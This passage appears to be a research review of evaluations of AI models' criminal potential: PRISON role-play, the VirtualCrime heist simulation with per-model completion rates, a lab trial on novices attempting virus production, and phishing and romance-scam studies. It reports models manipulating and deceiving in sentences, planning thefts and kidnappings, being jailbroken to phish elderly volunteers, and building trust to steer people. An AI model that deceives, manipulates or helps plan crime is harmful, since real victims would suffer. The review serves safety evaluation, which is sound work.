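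AgentHarm also gives some evidence about how well models adapt. When a model invents a file name, for instance, the tool returns an error and the model can try again. GPT-3.5 Turbo invented such details more often than GPT-4o and was worse at recovering from the errors, a difference that a quiz about facts would not have revealed.

### Playing a criminal

Most crimes also involve dealing with other people, such as victims, witnesses and the police. In *PRISON*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2025) examined what models say in such situations. They used GPT-4o to rewrite parts of the plots of ten crime films as 60 scenarios with new names and settings. None of the models they checked could identify the original films.

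Eight models played characters in these scenarios for five turns, sometimes with an explicit criminal instruction and sometimes with only the background. GPT-4o then checked each sentence for false statements, framing someone else, psychological manipulation, faked emotion and excuses for wrongdoing.

Every model showed at least one trait in more than half of its sentences. The criminal instruction raised the rate by only about 5% in most models. Manipulation was the most common trait, at around 40%. The judge seems fairly reliable, since it found traits in only 0.48% of sentences from harmless scenarios, and its labels were 91.6% accurate in a sample that two people reviewed.

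Wu, Hong and colleagues define criminal potential as the risk of harmful behaviour such as deception, not how much a model could contribute to a real crime. A model can write convincing lies for a character without deceiving anyone, as a novelist does. The trait rate also counts clumsy and clever lies equally.

The same models then played detectives with less information, and on average identified the exact set of traits in 44% of sentences. That may be little better than calling every sentence innocent, which would have been right somewhat less than half the time.

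More capable models didn't consistently show more criminal traits. GPT-4o's rate was about 15% lower than GPT-3.5 Turbo's, while Qwen-Max's was about 10% higher than the weaker Qwen2.5-72B's. If stronger models generally know more about crime, that knowledge doesn't seem to determine the rate.

### Committing a simulated crime

In *VirtualCrime*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that the characters in PRISON can't succeed or fail at their crimes. In their own simulation, a model leads a team of up to four people through a text-based world, such as a hospital, a ship or a prison. The model tries to complete one of 40 tasks, including theft, kidnapping and sabotage, while guards and police try to stop it.

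The model chooses one action per turn. A judge model decides whether the action is feasible and gives a probability for each possible outcome. The program then picks an outcome at random. Another language model works out how the world changes and how the guards react. A run lasts up to 60 turns, but ends early if the team completes the task, gets caught or goes 30 turns without progress.

Tang and colleagues mainly measure execution by the average probability that an action doesn't fail. They took the median of the results from four judge models. The table also shows how often each model completed the whole crime, based on about 120 runs per model.

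| Model | Actions that didn't fail | Crimes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1% | 30.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.2% | 62.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.2% | 14.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.0% | 42.5% |
| Doubao 1.6 | 79.9% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 76.4% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.4% | 35.0% |

Four of the eight models had a success rate above 80% per action, but the rank correlation between the two columns is exactly zero, so the success rate per action doesn't predict which models completed the most crimes.

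One reason is that an action the judge classifies as safe, such as walking somewhere or keeping watch, fails only if it is impossible. A model that spends most of its turns looking around can therefore score highly without getting any closer to its goal. Small failure rates also compound. If a crime took ten risky actions, each with an independent 84% chance of success and no second tries, the team would complete it only 17% of the time.

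The second column comes closer to measuring criminal potential, but it depends on a single judge. Doubao 1.6 judged all of these runs and controlled the simulated world, and it also completed the most crimes as a player. Tang and colleagues found no sign that judges favoured their own models, but they checked this only for the success of individual actions.

Five people, including AI researchers and engineers, also played the game and solved 19 of the 40 tasks (47.5%). Up to three people tried each task, and it counted as solved if any of them succeeded. Three models completed a larger share of their runs, but this doesn't show that they are better at crime than people. The human players were there mainly to show that the tasks were possible, and language models may be unusually likely to accept another language model's plans. Two human reviewers gave the judge an average of 4.3 out of 5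 and the model controlling the world 4.57, but nobody tested whether the plans would work in a real building.

The prompts also told the models that they were in a simulation, which may have made them more willing to take part. After the runs, Tang and colleagues asked the models about what they had done. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer 4.5% of the time under the neutral prompt, but 73.2% of the time when the prompt claimed that someone had carried out the plan in real life and that responsibility was at stake. Six of the eight models never refused under either prompt. Because the questions were about past actions, the refusals don't show whether Claude would have refused to plan a real crime.

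The models' most sophisticated behaviour was social. Judge models gave Qwen3-Max the top mark for deception in 25.2% of runs, but no model got the top mark for technical sophistication in more than 3.3% of runs. A test of technical facts would therefore miss much of what helped these models. However, simulated guards may be easier to fool than real ones.

### Help in a real laboratory

None of these tests measures hands-on skill or compares a model with a web search. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did both in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They gave 77 people access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 only the internet.

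Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks represented stages in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did so. The risk ratio, the first share divided by the second, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by about three quarters to models multiplying it by about 2.6.

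The estimate is so uncertain because very few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the 6.6% rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success to about 12%. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 300–400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase.

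Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059). Those with models also finished about six days sooner on average. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

The researchers also combined the tasks in one analysis and estimated that models multiply success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, but the trial doesn't establish one.

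This is much less than one might expect from the models' test scores. One of the available models, OpenAI's o3, had outscored most expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices struggle to ask the right questions or recognise a wrong answer, whereas benchmark questions come from experts who know what to ask. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone's hands teaches things that text can't.

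This null result doesn't show that models can't help with biological weapons. The trial tested novices, who may benefit less than people with some training, and the best models have done better on virology tests since mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

The trial may also have made the work easier than it would be for a real criminal. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain their own materials, and never had to combine the tasks into a single project. A model's help could be more or less valuable to someone without these advantages, and the trial can't show which.

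### Persuasion and scale in fraud

Fraud requires much less manual skill, and its success often depends on persuading people. Two phishing studies, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) and *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), sent deceptive emails to volunteers and measured how many clicked a link.

| Who wrote the emails | 2023, 112 people | 2024, 101 people |
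|---|---|---|
| Control emails | 19–28% | 12% |
| Language model alone | 30–44% | 54% |
| Human experts | 69–79% | 54% |
| Model with human help | 43–81% | 56% |

GPT-4's emails did much worse than the human-written ones in 2023, but a year later the fully automated emails did as well as the experts' emails. Better models may explain some of this, but the studies used different people and methods, and the results for human-written emails also differed considerably between them. If the 2024 groups were equal in size, each had about 25 people, and the margin of error on the 54% would be around 20 points.

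In the 2024 study, about 40% of the people who received AI-written emails said that personal details made the message more trustworthy, compared with about 20% of those who received the human experts' emails. A model needs to find these facts about the recipient and use them well, and a test of criminal knowledge measures neither ability.

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked a link, a success rate of 4.5% per email. The volunteers knew they were in a study about email, so they may have been more careful than usual, but someone who clicks a link doesn't necessarily lose money. The study had no human-written emails for comparison, so it shows that these emails could deceive people but not that the models gave the sender an advantage.

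A model can be useful to a fraudster even if it is less persuasive than a person, because it can contact many more people. If a ticket seller persuades 10% of 100 people to see a magic show and an automated system persuades only 2% of 10,000, the seller fills 10 seats and the system fills 200. A test of knowledge or persuasion would rate the seller at least as highly because it doesn't measure scale.

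Romance scams depend even more on conversation. Criminals spend weeks building a relationship online before pushing the victim into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people from inside these operations, many of them victims of trafficking. In one operation with about 300 staff, 87% worked on making contact and building trust, mostly by following scripts.

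All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They mainly used it to improve the tone of messages, translate them and draft replies. Criminals therefore already find models useful for ordinary language tasks. The insiders said cost was the main obstacle to full automation, because forced labour was still cheaper. Senior staff handled the final stage, when the victim hands over large sums.

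Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a model could build trust. For a week, 22 people exchanged messages with two partners they believed were human, but one was a system built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The AI partner persuaded 46% of them and the human partner 18%, and participants reported trusting the AI partner more.

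The comparison may exaggerate the model's advantage. The AI partner recommended a productivity app, while the human partner recommended a puzzle app, which may have appealed to fewer people. The human partners had only six hours of training, so experienced scammers might have done better. Still, a model can evidently build enough trust in a week to get some people to do what it asks. This didn't require knowledge of shell companies or money laundering, which VENOM's fraud questions cover.

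None of these fraud studies compared people using a model with similar people using only a web search. The 2024 phishing results suggest that a model could replace an expert, but they don't show how much it would help an amateur who could copy a scam from the internet.

### What recall scores predict

VENOM tested the same four models on criminal facts and on planning, but the results show no clear link between the two. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the most coherent plans, followed by Qwen2.5-32B, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B. When the models answered without explaining their reasoning, they ranked in the same order on the multiple-choice factual questions and in the reverse order on the open-ended ones. With only four models, and coherence scores about two points apart, either pattern could be a coincidence.

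AgentHarm, PRISON, VirtualCrime and the fraud studies didn't test what their models knew about crime. In the laboratory trial, people could switch freely between models, so the results can't show whether a model with a higher knowledge score helps more. No study covered here has tested whether recall scores predict success at a real task that resembles a crime.

Recall probably matters most when a crime depends on specialised facts that are hard to find or check, and least when it depends on persuasion. A trial could test this guess by giving some novices only the internet, others a model with a low knowledge score, and others a model with a high one. The trial would need a harmless task that more than 5–7% of people can complete, or a way to count partial progress, as Hong and colleagues did with their 22 steps.
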